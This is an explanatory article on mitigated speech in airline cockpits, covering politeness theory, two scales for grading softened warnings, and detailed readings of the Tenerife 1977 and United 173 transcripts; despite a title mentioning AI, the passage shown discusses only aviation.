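# Softened warnings: cockpit hierarchy, indirect speech and concerns about AI behaviour

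## How rank shapes the way crew members warn a captain

Mitigated speech is wording that makes a request, report or warning more indirect or tentative, so that it is less likely to offend. For example, a passenger who wants the driver to slow down might remark that the road looks icy. Linguists first treated the habit as part of politeness. Air safety researchers became interested in it because of cockpit voice recorders. Transcripts from several accidents show a crew member noticing a danger and mentioning it mildly to the captain, after which the flight continued much as before. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell later popularised the idea in his book *Outliers* (2008). CMCrossroads' *The Power of Language* quotes him as defining mitigated speech as an attempt to "downplay or sugarcoat" one's meaning.

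That definition assumes that the speaker had a firm meaning and held some of it back. Transcripts rarely show whether this was true. A mild warning that changed nothing may have failed because it was mild, but it may also have been mild because the speaker was unsure, and in some cases the captain may have understood it and carried on anyway. The same uncertainty arises wherever a junior person reports a hazard to someone with the power to act on it, including at companies that build AI systems.

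### The crew and the captain's authority

Until the early 1980s, the flight deck of a widebody airliner held at least a captain, a first officer and a flight engineer, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Crew size varied on smaller jets. Boeing designed the 737 for two pilots, but United Airlines had to fly it with three crew members until 1981, at a time when pilots' unions strongly opposed removing the engineer, according to the same article.

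The captain commanded the aircraft. The first officer was the second pilot, also qualified to fly it, and at most airlines the two took turns at the controls. Whoever was not flying worked the radio, read the checklists and watched what the other pilot did. The captain outranked the first officer no matter who was flying, so a first officer watching the captain fly might have to correct a superior.

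The flight engineer sat behind the pilots at a separate panel and looked after the engines, fuel, electrical power, hydraulics and cabin pressure. The Federal Aviation Administration's 1971 *Flight Engineer Written Test Guide* describes the engineer as "primarily a technical expert". Candidates could qualify through three years of aircraft maintenance, an engineering degree with some practical experience, or time as a pilot, among other routes. An engineer could therefore know more about the fuel system than either pilot and still rank below both. Krifka, Martens and Schwarz, in *Group Interaction in the Cockpit*, describe the post as having fewer rights and less status than the first officer's.

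At U.S. airlines, the flight engineer was often a pilot near the start of a career. NYCAviation describes the seat as a good place to learn the company's procedures from two experienced pilots while on probation. In Smithsonian magazine's *Confessions of a Flight Engineer*, a woman who held the job at Trans World Airlines in 1996 recalls that new recruits were advised to make sure nobody learned their names in their first year. The advice was about avoiding quarrels with schedulers, drinking in uniform and breaking flying rules, and nobody told her to keep quiet about hazards. Still, an engineer whose job depended on going unnoticed had a reason to word warnings carefully.

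The general rule in American law makes the captain directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation, in wording that AIN (2018) calls largely unchanged since the 1930s. The rules for airlines go further. A section dating from 1964, reproduced with later amendments in eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations*, gives the captain "full control and authority in the operation of the aircraft, without limitation" over the other crew members and their duties. This holds even if the captain lacks the certificate for a duty, so a captain with no engineer's licence may overrule the engineer about fuel. In an emergency, the captain may also depart from the regulations as far as safety requires.

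The dispatcher, who plans the flight with the captain from the ground, may declare an emergency and act if he knows of one and cannot reach the aircraft. The same sections give no similar power to the first officer or the flight engineer.

Crew members other than the captain have to rely on persuasion. *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents* (Goguen, Linde and Murphy, 1986), a report for NASA on accident transcripts, uses the term "draft order" for an action that someone other than the captain proposes. It becomes an order only when the captain ratifies it, aloud or tacitly. Similarly, the captain can direct the whole crew to look at a problem, while the others can only suggest that it deserves a look.

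### What a sentence does, and what it costs the hearer

Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in lectures at Harvard in 1955, starts from the observation that people use sentences to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* credits the idea with drawing attention to uses of language other than describing reality. Someone who says "I declare this bridge open" in the right circumstances opens the bridge. Warning, ordering, promising and asking are acts of the same general kind. Goguen and colleagues separate what a sentence is about (its propositional content) from what the speaker does with it (its social force). "Close the window", "The window is closed" and "Is the window closed?" have the same content, but the first is an order, the second a report and the third a question.

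Force can also travel indirectly. The philosopher John Searle explained how with a list of conditions that a directive, meaning an order or a request, has to meet:

- the hearer is able to do the thing;
- the sentence concerns a future act of the hearer;
- the speaker wants the hearer to do it;
- the utterance counts as an attempt to bring it about.

A speaker can issue a directive by asking whether the hearer can do something, stating a wish that it be done, or giving a reason to do it. A first officer who wants the captain to turn right might say "Can you turn right here?", "I'd like you to turn right" or "There's a storm ahead". With the last of these, the captain has to infer the request. Captains also speak indirectly. One quoted by Goguen and colleagues told his crew that what he needed was the wind, which in context meant "give me the wind".

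An order also requires the speaker to have authority over the hearer, and a first officer has no authority over the captain. A first officer's imperative is phrased as an order but counts, in both law and speech act theory, as an urgent request. Some of a subordinate's indirectness may therefore reflect an accurate understanding that the captain decides, rather than shyness or good manners.

Indirect speech is harder to understand because the hearer must infer what the speaker wants. Krifka and colleagues faced this problem when they sorted cockpit talk into types. They counted "Why don't you close the door?" as a command, although it has the form of a question. They would have counted "It is cold in here" as a report, since nobody could be sure that the speaker meant anything more. If linguists with a transcript and plenty of time cannot tell whether such a remark is a request, a captain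 in the middle of an approach may miss the request altogether.

The best-known explanation for why people soften what they say, despite the drawbacks, comes from Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987), the core of which first appeared in 1978. It builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", which Brown and Levinson define as "the public self-image that every member wants to claim for himself" (quoted in Duy Tan University's *Politeness theory and the concept of face*). HEC Paris' *Supports politeness and face saving* (2023) describes two sides of face. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act freely, without impositions. Requests and commands threaten negative face. A correction can threaten both, because it presses the hearer to change course and implies a mistake.

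Pointing out a mistake threatens a pilot's standing more when the mistake is serious. *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, by Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology, brings together her work with Judith Orasanu of NASA's Ames Research Center. They contrast a small oversight with an "altitude bust", in which a pilot flies through the height that air traffic control assigned. Pointing out the altitude bust is more threatening because it calls the pilot's skill into question with the rest of the crew listening. Politeness theory therefore predicts softer wording for the altitude bust than for the oversight, which is worrying because larger errors are often more dangerous.

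The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a somewhat different reason for speaking indirectly. In his account, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Sometimes Indirect Speech Is the Most Direct Course of Action*, a blunt sentence makes its message common knowledge, meaning that each party knows it and knows the other knows it. An indirect sentence can convey the message without putting their relationship in question. On a flight deck, "That ridge looks close" lets the captain climb as if on his own initiative. It also lets him do nothing without either party having to admit that he rejected a warning.

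How much a crew member risks by challenging a captain depends on the company and the country. According to eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, Brown and Levinson hold that politeness is based on face in all cultures, though the details differ. Critics reply that the theory centres on the individual's wants and fits poorly where people think first of the group. Power distance is the degree to which people in a group or country accept unequal authority as normal. Surveys of pilots have measured it by asking, for instance, whether they agree that crew members should not question the captain unless safety is at stake. Fischer and Orasanu observe that the answers do not show how a pilot would question the captain.

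### Two scales of mitigation

Goguen and colleagues devised a four-level scale to grade wording across the accident transcripts they studied. They illustrated it with a single request about a window.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Aggravated | "Listen, close that damn window right now." |
| Direct | "Close the window." |
| Low mitigation | "Would you close the window?" |
| High mitigation | "Please, would you mind closing the window?" |

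Direct speech is the zero point on the scale used by Goguen and colleagues. Questions soften a request, as do verbs such as "would", "might" and "could", and appeals for agreement such as "right?" and "OK?". Aggravation has only one level because it is rarer and speakers have fewer ways to produce it. The scale has four levels in all because native speakers could not reliably tell more of them apart. Goguen and colleagues also had six airline crew members grade 31 utterances. The crew members' ratings matched the researchers' own about 80 per cent of the time, which just met the standard the researchers had set. The scale is therefore usable, although raters disagree fairly often about single sentences.

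The better-known scale has six grades. Gladwell took it from Fischer and Orasanu, who developed it for experiments on how pilots would correct each other's errors. In their example, the weather radar shows a thunderstorm, and the pilot who is not flying wants the other to avoid it. A "return" is an echo on the radar screen, and to "deviate" is to leave the planned course.

| Grade | The warning | What the hearer has to supply |
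|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | Nothing |
| Crew obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | Who acts, and how far to turn |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | Who acts, which way to go, and whether to agree |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | The decision, although the question assumes that there will be a turn |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | The direction, and whether one person's opinion calls for action |
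| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | The whole plan |

Gladwell presents these six forms as a ladder. Fischer and Orasanu are more careful. They call commands the most direct form and hints the least direct, and they rank suggestions below obligation statements in force, but they do not claim that the steps between forms are equal. They classify sentences by what each one specifies, so a researcher can sort them into the six groups without judging how polite each one is.

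The two scales can also give different results. "That return at 25 miles looks mean" contains no "please" or "might". It is a blunt report, and is soft only when taken as a request to turn. A hint may also give the storm's location, the most useful fact in the conversation, which the bare command leaves out. Fischer and Orasanu treat such reasons separately and note that a speaker can add one to a direct request, for example by mentioning the storm cells on the radar and then proposing a 30-degree turn.

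### Deference and doubt in the same words

"I think" appears in two of the six warnings about the storm, but it doesn't necessarily mean that either speaker is in doubt. A first officer on a night approach might say, "I think we may be low." She may have checked the altimeter against the chart, concluded that the aircraft is 300 feet too low, and used "I think" and "may" out of courtesy to the captain. Or she may have two instruments that disagree, or be unsure which height on the chart applies, in which case her words accurately describe what she knows. She may also be fairly sure and also a little afraid of the captain.

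Goguen and colleagues argue that speakers convey in any utterance both their understanding of the situation and their understanding of their relation to the hearer. This distinction separates mitigation, which concerns the relation, from expressed doubt, which is wording that reports the speaker's real uncertainty about the situation. English uses much the same vocabulary for both. "Might" and "could", for example, can soften a request or indicate that something is possible but not certain.

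A captain cannot tell from the sentence alone whether a softened warning reflects deference or uncertainty. Fischer and Orasanu warn that listeners may mistake politeness for indecisiveness and take the speaker's intention too lightly. Conversely, a captain who has learned to ignore the softening may hear a guess as a firm finding. Someone who reads the transcript years later has even less to go on, since print loses the tone of voice and the recorder never captured gestures such as pointing. Goguen and colleagues state that mitigation is a linguistic category, not a psychological one. A high score on their scale describes only the words, so attributing them to deference requires further evidence, such as what the instruments showed, what the speaker had said earlier, or whether the speaker tried again when nothing happened.

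The right remedy depends on how sure the first officer is. One who is sure of a problem but mentions it mildly could learn to speak more plainly. If the officer is unsure, speaking plainly would overstate the case, and the officer instead needs a better look at the instruments or a captain who treats doubt as reason enough to check.

Safety voice means speaking up about a perceived hazard to someone of equal or higher rank. Safety listening is how the hearer responds, from dismissing or ignoring the concern to acting on it. A captain who hears "I think we may be low" can look at the altimeter or ask how low, without first working out whether the speaker said "may" out of politeness or doubt.

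## Tenerife, 1977: a question during the take-off run

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 was taking off in fog from Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, when its flight engineer asked whether another aircraft was off the runway. The captain answered within about a second that it was. Their aircraft then struck the other one, a Pan American 747. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history. The transcript only partly supports a common reading among writers on cockpit communication, that the engineer suspected the runway was blocked but was too in awe of his captain to say so plainly.

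### How two 747s came to share a runway

Neither crew had planned to land at Tenerife. KLM 4805, a charter flight from Amsterdam, and Pan Am 1736, from Los Angeles and New York, were both bound for Las Palmas on Gran Canaria. A bomb exploded in the passenger terminal there, and the threat of a second one closed the airport. According to the FAA's study of the accident, *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, much of the Las Palmas traffic was diverted to Los Rodeos, on Tenerife. Parked aircraft crowded the apron and made the parallel taxiway unusable, so departing crews had to taxi along the runway.

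When Las Palmas reopened, the Pan Am crew were ready to leave, but the KLM aircraft blocked their way. The KLM captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, had let his passengers off and then took on 55,500 litres of fuel for a flight of about 25 minutes. Investigators believed he wanted to avoid a long wait for fuel at Las Palmas.

He was also short of time. Until December 1976, a Dutch captain could extend his crew's working day at his own discretion. A new law ended this, and a captain who exceeded the limit now risked a fine, prison or the loss of his licence. The limit had become so complicated to calculate that KLM urged crews to ask the company for it. Van Zanten radioed the operations office in Amsterdam, where staff told him he would probably stay within the limit if he took off before a certain time.

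Meanwhile, low cloud drifted across the airport. Visibility on the runway fell from two or three kilometres to 300 metres in 12 minutes. The controllers could not see either aircraft, and the runway's centre-line lights were out of service.

The KLM crew taxied to the far end of the runway and turned to face back along it. The Pan Am crew followed them down the same runway, instructed to leave by the third exit on the left. That exit required a turn of roughly 135 degrees, according to NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*, an annotated version of the official transcript. The fourth exit was much easier for a 747. The Pan Am crew passed the third and continued towards the fourth, so they were still on the runway when the KLM crew were ready to take off.

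### The last 66 seconds

A crew needs two permissions before take-off. The air traffic control (ATC) clearance gives the route to fly after leaving the ground, and the take-off clearance allows the aircraft to start rolling. The KLM crew had neither when their aircraft reached the end of the runway.

At 17:05:41.5, the first officer, Klaas Meurs, told van Zanten to wait because they had no ATC clearance. Van Zanten said he knew and told Meurs to ask for it. Meurs then radioed that the aircraft was ready for take-off and waiting for its ATC clearance. The controller replied that KLM was "cleared to the Papa beacon", and gave a height to climb to and a right turn to make "after takeoff". The message described a route, but it included the words "cleared" and "takeoff".

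Meurs began to read the route back at 17:06:09.6. Van Zanten released the brakes a second and a half later and said "Let's go ... check thrust" while Meurs was still talking to the tower. Meurs finished at 17:06:17.8 with "we're now (at takeoff)". The brackets in the official transcript mark words the transcribers were unsure of. *Human Factors: Tenerife Revisited* (McCreary, Pollard et al., 1998) gives "We are now — eh — taking off" as the other possibility.

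The controller took the message to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting. He answered "OK" and then, after a pause, told KLM to stand by for take-off until he called. According to McCreary and colleagues, the Pan Am captain had noticed that KLM might take the route clearance as permission to take off. His first officer, Robert Bragg, therefore radioed that Pan Am was still taxiing down the runway, at almost the same moment as the controller's reply.

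The two transmissions interfered with each other and caused a squeal in the KLM cockpit. According to times published by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the squeal began 1.2 seconds after the controller started to speak and lasted 2.7 seconds, until just after he had finished. The KLM crew could therefore hear his "OK" more clearly than his instruction to wait. The Spanish investigators nevertheless judged that the instruction was not unintelligible, in a passage that the FAA reproduces.

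Two more messages reached the KLM cockpit without interference. At 17:06:25.5, the controller asked Pan Am to report when the runway was clear. The crew began replying that they would do so at 17:06:29.6, according to the radio log reprinted in Australian Aviation's *Air Safety, Tragedy at Teneriffe* (1979). KLM's flight engineer, Willem Schreuder, asked his question less than three seconds later.

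The Pan Am crew saw the KLM 747 come out of the fog about nine and a half seconds before impact. Their captain opened the throttles to get off the runway but had too little time, and the two aircraft collided at 17:06:47.4. All 248 people on the KLM aircraft died, along with 335 of the 396 on the Pan Am aircraft.

### How softly the crew spoke

The transcript contains four utterances by the first officer or the engineer that might have stopped the take-off. The table shows where each falls on Goguen and colleagues' four-level scale and among Fischer and Orasanu's six forms of request. The seconds are counted from the utterance's time in the transcript to the collision.

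| Time | Words | Seconds left | Four-level scale | Six-form scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:05:41.5 | First officer to captain: "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance." | 66 | Direct | Command, with a reason |
| 17:06:17.8 (end of call) | First officer to tower: "we're now (at takeoff)" | 30 | Direct | None, since it requests nothing |
| 17:06:32.4 | Engineer to captain: "Is he not clear, then?" | 15 | Low mitigation | Hint |
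| 17:06:34.7 | Engineer to captain: "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" | 13 | Low mitigation | Hint |

The first officer's "Wait a minute" seems direct rather than soft. It is an imperative followed by a fact, and the captain accepted it by waiting and telling Meurs to call the tower. The captain's answer, "No, I know that", also saved him some face by denying that he had needed the reminder.

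Meurs's remark was weak because it mentioned the missing ATC clearance but not the take-off clearance. Once the controller had read out the route, Meurs's stated reason for waiting no longer applied. A captain eager to leave could conclude that nothing else was missing, and van Zanten released the brakes about three seconds after the controller stopped speaking. At this point, a more exact warning might have helped more than a blunter one.

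Meurs's radio call is difficult to grade as a warning because he addressed it to the tower. It contains no softening words, but it does not ask anyone to do anything. The Spanish investigators criticised him for adding the phrase to his read-back "instead of requesting take-off clearance" or pointing out that the crew did not have it. The words were so unclear that when the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first heard the tower recording together, almost none of them understood that the aircraft was taking off.

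Meurs may have known they had no permission and hoped the tower would object, which would have spared him from correcting his captain twice in half a minute. Or he may have believed, like van Zanten, that they had permission to take off. A third possible explanation is his workload. The read-back took about eight seconds, the aircraft began to move near the start of it, and Meurs had to repeat a height, a heading and a radio bearing correctly while the engines accelerated. The recording doesn't show which explanation is right, because his few words are consistent with all three.

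The engineer's question is the most likely example of mitigation. If Schreuder wanted the captain to stop, the captain had to infer it. On the four-level scale, the question form is only a mild softening, and Schreuder used no "please", "might" or "perhaps". On the six-form scale, however, his words are a hint, the least direct form, because they name a possible problem without proposing an action.

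Schreuder asked his question twice. Van Zanten had not caught it the first time and said "What do you say?", so Schreuder repeated it and added the name of the other airline. He was more specific the second time, as people are when someone has misheard them, but no more forceful. After the captain's emphatic "Oh, yes" at 17:06:35.7, neither Schreuder nor Meurs objected again. The Spanish report puts the collision about 13 seconds after that answer, though the times in the transcript give just under 12.

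### What the captain's standing can explain

Van Zanten was KLM's chief instructor, and the airline had used his photograph in its advertising. McCreary and colleagues write that he had taught for more than ten years and had been flying regular routes again for only a short time. He had also recently tested Meurs on a check flight, and might do so again. Meurs was an experienced pilot but new to the 747. According to the official report, he had about 9,200 flying hours, 95 of them on that aircraft. McCreary and colleagues are therefore wrong to say this was his first flight as a co-pilot.

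In their case study, McCreary and colleagues set out the usual reading in full. They suggest that the captain's prestige may have intimidated both men into "overly subordinate behavior". They also cite the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who reported that the first officer phrased statements as questions and hedged them, and they conclude that neither man challenged the captain's decision.

The transcript of the final minute contradicts that conclusion. Meurs used a statement to tell the captain to wait. After the take-off had begun, Schreuder asked whether the runway was clear, which challenged the decision even though he phrased it as a question. The usual reading is more persuasive about what followed. Schreuder stopped asking after one answer, although nobody had checked that the runway was clear and hundreds of lives depended on it.

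The Spanish investigators also cited the captain's reputation, but gave it a different role. They wrote that the first officer and engineer objected no further, "perhaps influenced by his great prestige", which made it "difficult to imagine an error of this magnitude". This explains their silence after the captain's answer, but it doesn't explain why Schreuder had asked a question in the first place, and it has little to do with politeness.

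Another passage of the official report similarly suggests that the circumstances could have led Meurs to ask nothing, "assuming that his captain was always right" (quoted in *Thảm họa sân bay Tenerife*, a Vietnamese-language article on the disaster). A first officer who assumes this has no firm warning to soften, because he trusts the captain's judgement more than his own. Training him to speak bluntly would help only if it also taught him that an expert captain can make an elementary mistake.

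The recording cannot show whether fear or persuasion had the stronger effect, because either may make a man fall silent. The investigators were right to use "perhaps" and "could have". All three members of the KLM crew died, so nobody could ask Meurs or Schreuder what they had believed.

### What the engineer could have known

Schreuder had good reason to be unsure. Throughout the taxi, the controller had called the Pan Am aircraft "Clipper", the airline's call sign, when he used a name at all. At 17:06:25.5 he called it "Papa Alpha 1736", spelling out the letters PA. The crew replied, without giving a call sign, that they would report when they were clear. Anyone who had missed the controller's request would have heard only that reply, from an unnamed pilot.

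According to the Spanish investigators, Schreuder asked his question when he heard that reply, and nobody in the KLM cockpit had reacted to the request before it. *Aircraft Accident Report* (1977), a human factors study by the American pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, supports this. In extracts given by *Thảm họa sân bay Tenerife*, the union's study group observed that both pilots faced "heavy demands on their attention" as visibility worsened, while the engineer had less to do, but held that he too had failed to take in the "Papa Alpha" message. He was probably the only one of the three with enough attention to spare to notice the reply, but he had to guess its meaning without having taken in the request.

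His wording fits that position. He asked in Dutch, "Is hij er niet af dan?", where "dan" means "then". The phrase suits someone who had supposed the other aircraft was gone and had just heard something that didn't fit. When he repeated the question, he dropped "then" and named the Pan American, perhaps to check that he had identified the speaker correctly. On this interpretation, he was expressing doubt, and "Stop, he's still on the runway" would have claimed more than he knew.

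The captain, Van Zanten, seems to have understood the question, because he answered "jawel", a Dutch word that contradicts a negative, as "si" does in French. An English "yes" to "Is he not clear?" could have meant either that the Pan Am aircraft was clear or that it was not, but "jawel" meant that it had left the runway. He could not see the aircraft through the fog, and no message had reported the runway clear, so he was stating an assumption as a fact.

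The transcript published by the FAA attributes the reply to Schreuder to the captain alone, although some versions of the argument suggest that both pilots answered him. Assurances from two pilots that he was mistaken would strengthen the case that he had been persuaded. The transcript also records no contradiction from Meurs, so Schreuder had an emphatic answer from one pilot and nothing from the other to suggest that it was wrong.

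A direct expression of doubt might have worked better. Schreuder could have said, "I don't know that he's clear. Stop." That would have been honest about his uncertainty and, unlike his question, plain about what he wanted. Asking the tower while continuing to accelerate would have been much less useful, because the controller's previous exchange with Pan Am had taken more than six seconds and only 15 remained when Schreuder first spoke. The safe response to his doubt was to abandon the take-off and check afterwards, although it is uncertain whether the aircraft could have stopped in time.

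The Pan Am crew, by comparison, voiced their doubts freely but still got the exit wrong. Their captain said he thought the controller had said "first", and Bragg offered to ask again. Bragg then asked the tower to confirm "the third intersection", stressing "third", and the controller counted to three for him. This confirmed the number but not which exit counted as the first. Later Bragg wondered aloud whether the controller was counting differently, but this time nobody called the tower. The Spanish investigators thought the crew should have asked which of the numbered exits the controller meant.

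### Spanish and Dutch accounts of the cause

The Spanish government released its findings after an 18-month investigation, according to Time's *A chilling plane crash report*. In Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), the investigators blamed four failings by the KLM captain:

- he took off without clearance;
- he did not obey the instruction to stand by;
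- he did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway;
- he told his engineer emphatically that the other aircraft had gone.

The investigators then asked how so experienced a pilot could have made a basic error "in spite of all the warnings repeatedly addressed to him". They evidently regarded the engineer's question as one of those warnings. They attributed the error mainly to the pressures on the captain: the limit on working hours, the worsening weather and the simultaneous radio calls. They also listed "inadequate language" as a contributing factor, but this referred to Meurs's radio call and the controller's "OK". They did not list the engineer's choice of words among the causes.

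Other passages of the Spanish report suggest that listening had become a problem well before Schreuder spoke. As the take-off approached, van Zanten seemed "a little absent" from the cockpit conversation and asked several times about the route to the end of the runway. The investigators also thought the crew's fixation on the thickening fog left them less able to take in what they heard. That would help to explain why neither pilot responded to the last two radio messages, which were clear and not deferential. It also suggests that a blunter warning from Schreuder might have failed to get through to van Zanten.

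Weick, as summarised by McCreary and colleagues, offered another explanation of the captain's error. People under stress tend to fall back on what they learned first or practised most. In a flight simulator, the instructor plays the controller and gives the take-off clearance himself. The captain had done this for ten years, so he might have started the real take-off without waiting for anyone else's permission. The idea is plausible, but it cannot be tested on a single pilot who died in the accident.

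In their comments on the Spanish report, the Dutch authorities disputed the emphasis on van Zanten. They accepted that he had started the take-off without clearance but maintained that he was fully convinced he had it. They attributed this to the crew and the tower misinterpreting each other's familiar phrases. They also stressed that the premature take-off led to a collision only because the Pan Am aircraft had missed its exit and was still on the runway.

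Several details support the Dutch view. Meurs had told the tower that he was ready for take-off and waiting for an ATC clearance. The crew could have thought that he was asking for both permissions at once, so a reply containing "cleared" and "takeoff" might have seemed to grant both. McCreary and colleagues also read his call as a request for both, whereas the Spanish investigators held that he had never requested the take-off clearance. The controller's "OK" came more than six seconds after the aircraft began moving, so it could have confirmed the mistake but cannot have caused it. The Dutch view does little to explain the captain's answer to Schreuder. Schreuder's question had given van Zanten reason to doubt that the Pan Am aircraft had gone, and even a valid clearance would not have told him where it was.

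The FAA gives the engineer's role more weight than either government did. It writes in its list of lessons that his "lack of insistence that the captain listen to him" resulted in the take-off continuing and in the accident. Schreuder might have prevented the collision by insisting, but the FAA's claim is too strong because his captain had heard and understood the question and confidently answered it without checking.

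The Spanish investigators recommended exact compliance with instructions and clearances, standard and unambiguous language on the radio, and keeping the word "take-off" out of controllers' route clearances. None of the three recommendations dealt with how crew members should challenge a captain. That became a central subject of crew resource management, a form of training that airlines introduced later.

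## United 173, 1978: fuel warnings that did not change the plan

The crew of United Airlines Flight 173 had about an hour to stop their captain, while the KLM engineer at Tenerife had about 15 seconds. On the evening of 28 December 1978, their DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while they worked on a landing gear fault and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. They mentioned the fuel repeatedly, the flight engineer most plainly, and their figures were roughly right. The engines ran out of fuel and the aircraft crashed in a suburb. Of the 189 people on board, 10 died: eight passengers, a flight attendant and the flight engineer.

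### An hour's fuel

Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had a good recording, and the captain had survived. According to their report, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the aircraft left Denver with 46,700 lb of fuel for a trip that needed 31,900 lb. The rest included a 45-minute reserve required by law and about 20 minutes' worth that the company added.

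The captain, Malburn McBroom, had more than 27,000 flying hours, about 5,500 of them as a DC-8 captain. The first officer, Beebe, had moved to the DC-8 six months earlier. The flight engineer, Forrest Mendenhall, had about 2,260 hours on the DC-8, so he knew the aircraft much better than Beebe did.

Beebe, who was flying, asked for the landing gear on the way into Portland. The gear dropped with a thump, the aircraft swung to the right, and only the nose-wheel light turned green. Corrosion had weakened a cylinder that normally slows the right main gear as it extends, so the gear fell freely. It came fully down but disabled a switch for the gear lights in the cockpit. At 17:12:20, McBroom told the approach controller that he had a gear problem and would stay at 5,000 feet.

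About 13,334 lb of fuel remained at that point, by the NTSB's figures. With the gear down and the flaps partly out, the engines burned about 220 lb a minute. The FAA's *Reported Fuel Time Line* (2022) starts from 13,332 lb, a trivial difference, and runs the sum forward:

13,332 lb ÷ 220 lb per minute = 60.6 minutes

That puts fuel exhaustion at 18:12:56, which is within a minute of what happened. The flight engineer reported two engines lost at 18:13:21, and 17 seconds later the captain said that they were all going.

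The crew could have done the same sum, since the flight deck had gauges for both fuel quantity and fuel flow. A pilot working from habit might have calculated a longer time. United's guidance allowed 7,800 lb for 45 minutes of holding at 5,000 feet with the gear and flaps up, or about 173 lb a minute. At that rate, 13,332 lb would have lasted 77 minutes. No remark on the recording shows anyone using either rate.

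### Ten mentions of fuel

The table compares the main remarks about fuel with the FAA's clock. For times the FAA did not calculate, the fuel figures use the same burn rate. Fuel is rounded to the nearest 10 lb, and the last column shows the time left until 18:12:56.

| Time | Remark | Answer | Calculated fuel (lb) | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17:40:47 | Captain tells United's staff by radio that he has about 7,000 lb and will hold for another 15 or 20 minutes | Staff later ask whether he will land at about 18:05, and he agrees | 7,070 | 32 |
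| 17:46:52 | First officer asks the engineer how much fuel they have | "Five thousand" | 5,740 | 26 |
| 17:48:54 | First officer asks the captain what the fuel shows | "Five" | 5,290 | 24 |
| 17:49:00 | Engineer mentions the fuel pump lights | Captain: "That's about right, the feed pumps are starting to blink" | 5,270 | 24 |
| 17:50:34 | Engineer: "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here" | "Right", apparently from an unidentified voice | 4,920 | 22 |
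| 17:52:17 onwards | Engineer tells United's staff in Portland that they will land with about 4,000 lb and have about 5,000 lb now | Staff ask whether the landing will be at about 18:05, and the captain says yes | 4,540 | 21 |
| 17:56:53 | First officer asks the engineer how much fuel he has now | 4,000 lb, 1,000 in each tank | 3,530 | 16 |
| 18:02:22 | Engineer: "We got about three on the fuel and that's it" | Captain: "Okay", then instructions in case the gear folds | 2,330 | 11 |
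| 18:03:23 | Captain tells the approach controller that he has 4,000 lb, then corrects it to 3,000 | The controller thanks him | 2,100 | 10 |
| 18:06:46 | First officer: "We're going to lose an engine" | Captain: "Why?" | 1,360 | 6 |

McBroom clearly heard the fuel figures, because he gave some of them himself, but nobody converted the pounds of fuel into minutes of flying time until the first engine failed. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, a study of the accident, describes the engineer's remark at 17:50 as the only indication of the fuel state that a crew member gave. That is true only if bare readings are excluded, though the engineer's remark was the only one that connected the fuel with time.

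The engineer's fuel readings also shifted in the dangerous direction, from about 700 lb too low at 17:46:52 to about 700 lb too high at 18:02:22. At the rate the plane was burning fuel, 700 lb lasted about three minutes. The total fuel gauge moved only in steps of 1,000 lb, each enough for about four and a half minutes of flying, so a crew member who reported "three" could have been reading it correctly.

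### "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low"

At about 17:50:20, McBroom asked Mendenhall for a landing data card, which would include the aircraft's weight, and told him to "figure about another fifteen minutes". Beebe asked, "Fifteen minutes?" McBroom confirmed it and said to allow three or four thousand pounds of fuel on top of the aircraft's weight without fuel. Mendenhall replied, "Not enough", then gave his warning.

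The warning is barely softened. "Not enough" contradicts the captain's plan, and "really" strengthens the next sentence. The warning is a statement without "might", "perhaps" or an appeal for agreement, so it counts as direct on the four-level scale used by Goguen and colleagues, whose NASA study later drew on this transcript. But among Fischer and Orasanu's six forms, it is closest to a hint, like the KLM engineer's question.

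Mendenhall did not say when the fuel would run out. He also did not demand that they land, so Captain McBroom had no proposal to accept or reject. McBroom could learn little from the word "low", because the crew had already begun to use the 45-minute reserve at about 17:35. A fuller warning might have been, "Fifteen minutes leaves us 1,600 pounds. That's seven minutes' flying, so we have to turn in now."

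Even that version would not have shown that a 15-minute hold was bound to end in a crash. If the aircraft had landed at 18:05, it would have been low on fuel but still under power. Mendenhall's prediction was accurate, but McBroom could accept it without changing his plan. Mendenhall also needed to say that 15 minutes was the limit.

Mendenhall's next actions make it hard to treat his remark as a firm warning that he had toned down. Thirteen seconds later, he gave the captain his landing figure: "Okay. Take three thousand pounds, two hundred and four." The aircraft weighed 201,927 lb without fuel, so 3,000 lb of fuel brought it to nearly 205,000 lb. He had used the lower of the captain's two suggestions, although at the FAA's burn rate about 1,600 lb would remain in 15 minutes. A minute later, McBroom told him to inform the Portland staff that they would land with 4,000 lb. He passed that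 on, along with a current figure of 5,000 lb. Both figures could be true only if the aircraft burned 1,000 lb in about 13 minutes, but it was burning that much in less than five.

Mendenhall may have known that the 4,000 lb figure was wrong and repeated it because the captain had told him to. That would be deference, but the wording of his warning would not show it. Or he may have correctly sensed that the fuel was getting low without working out how low. The recording fits either explanation.

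In *Safety Pilot Landmark Accident*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, Bruce Landsberg calls this the strongest statement the engineer would make. He suggests that everyone would probably have understood the urgency if Mendenhall had said that they would run out of fuel in about 15 minutes and crash, so they had to land at once. At 17:50, that estimate would have been wrong by seven minutes. It would have been accurate at about 17:58, but by then the captain had sent Mendenhall out of the cockpit to check on the cabin.

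### The gear, the cabin and a landing time that moved

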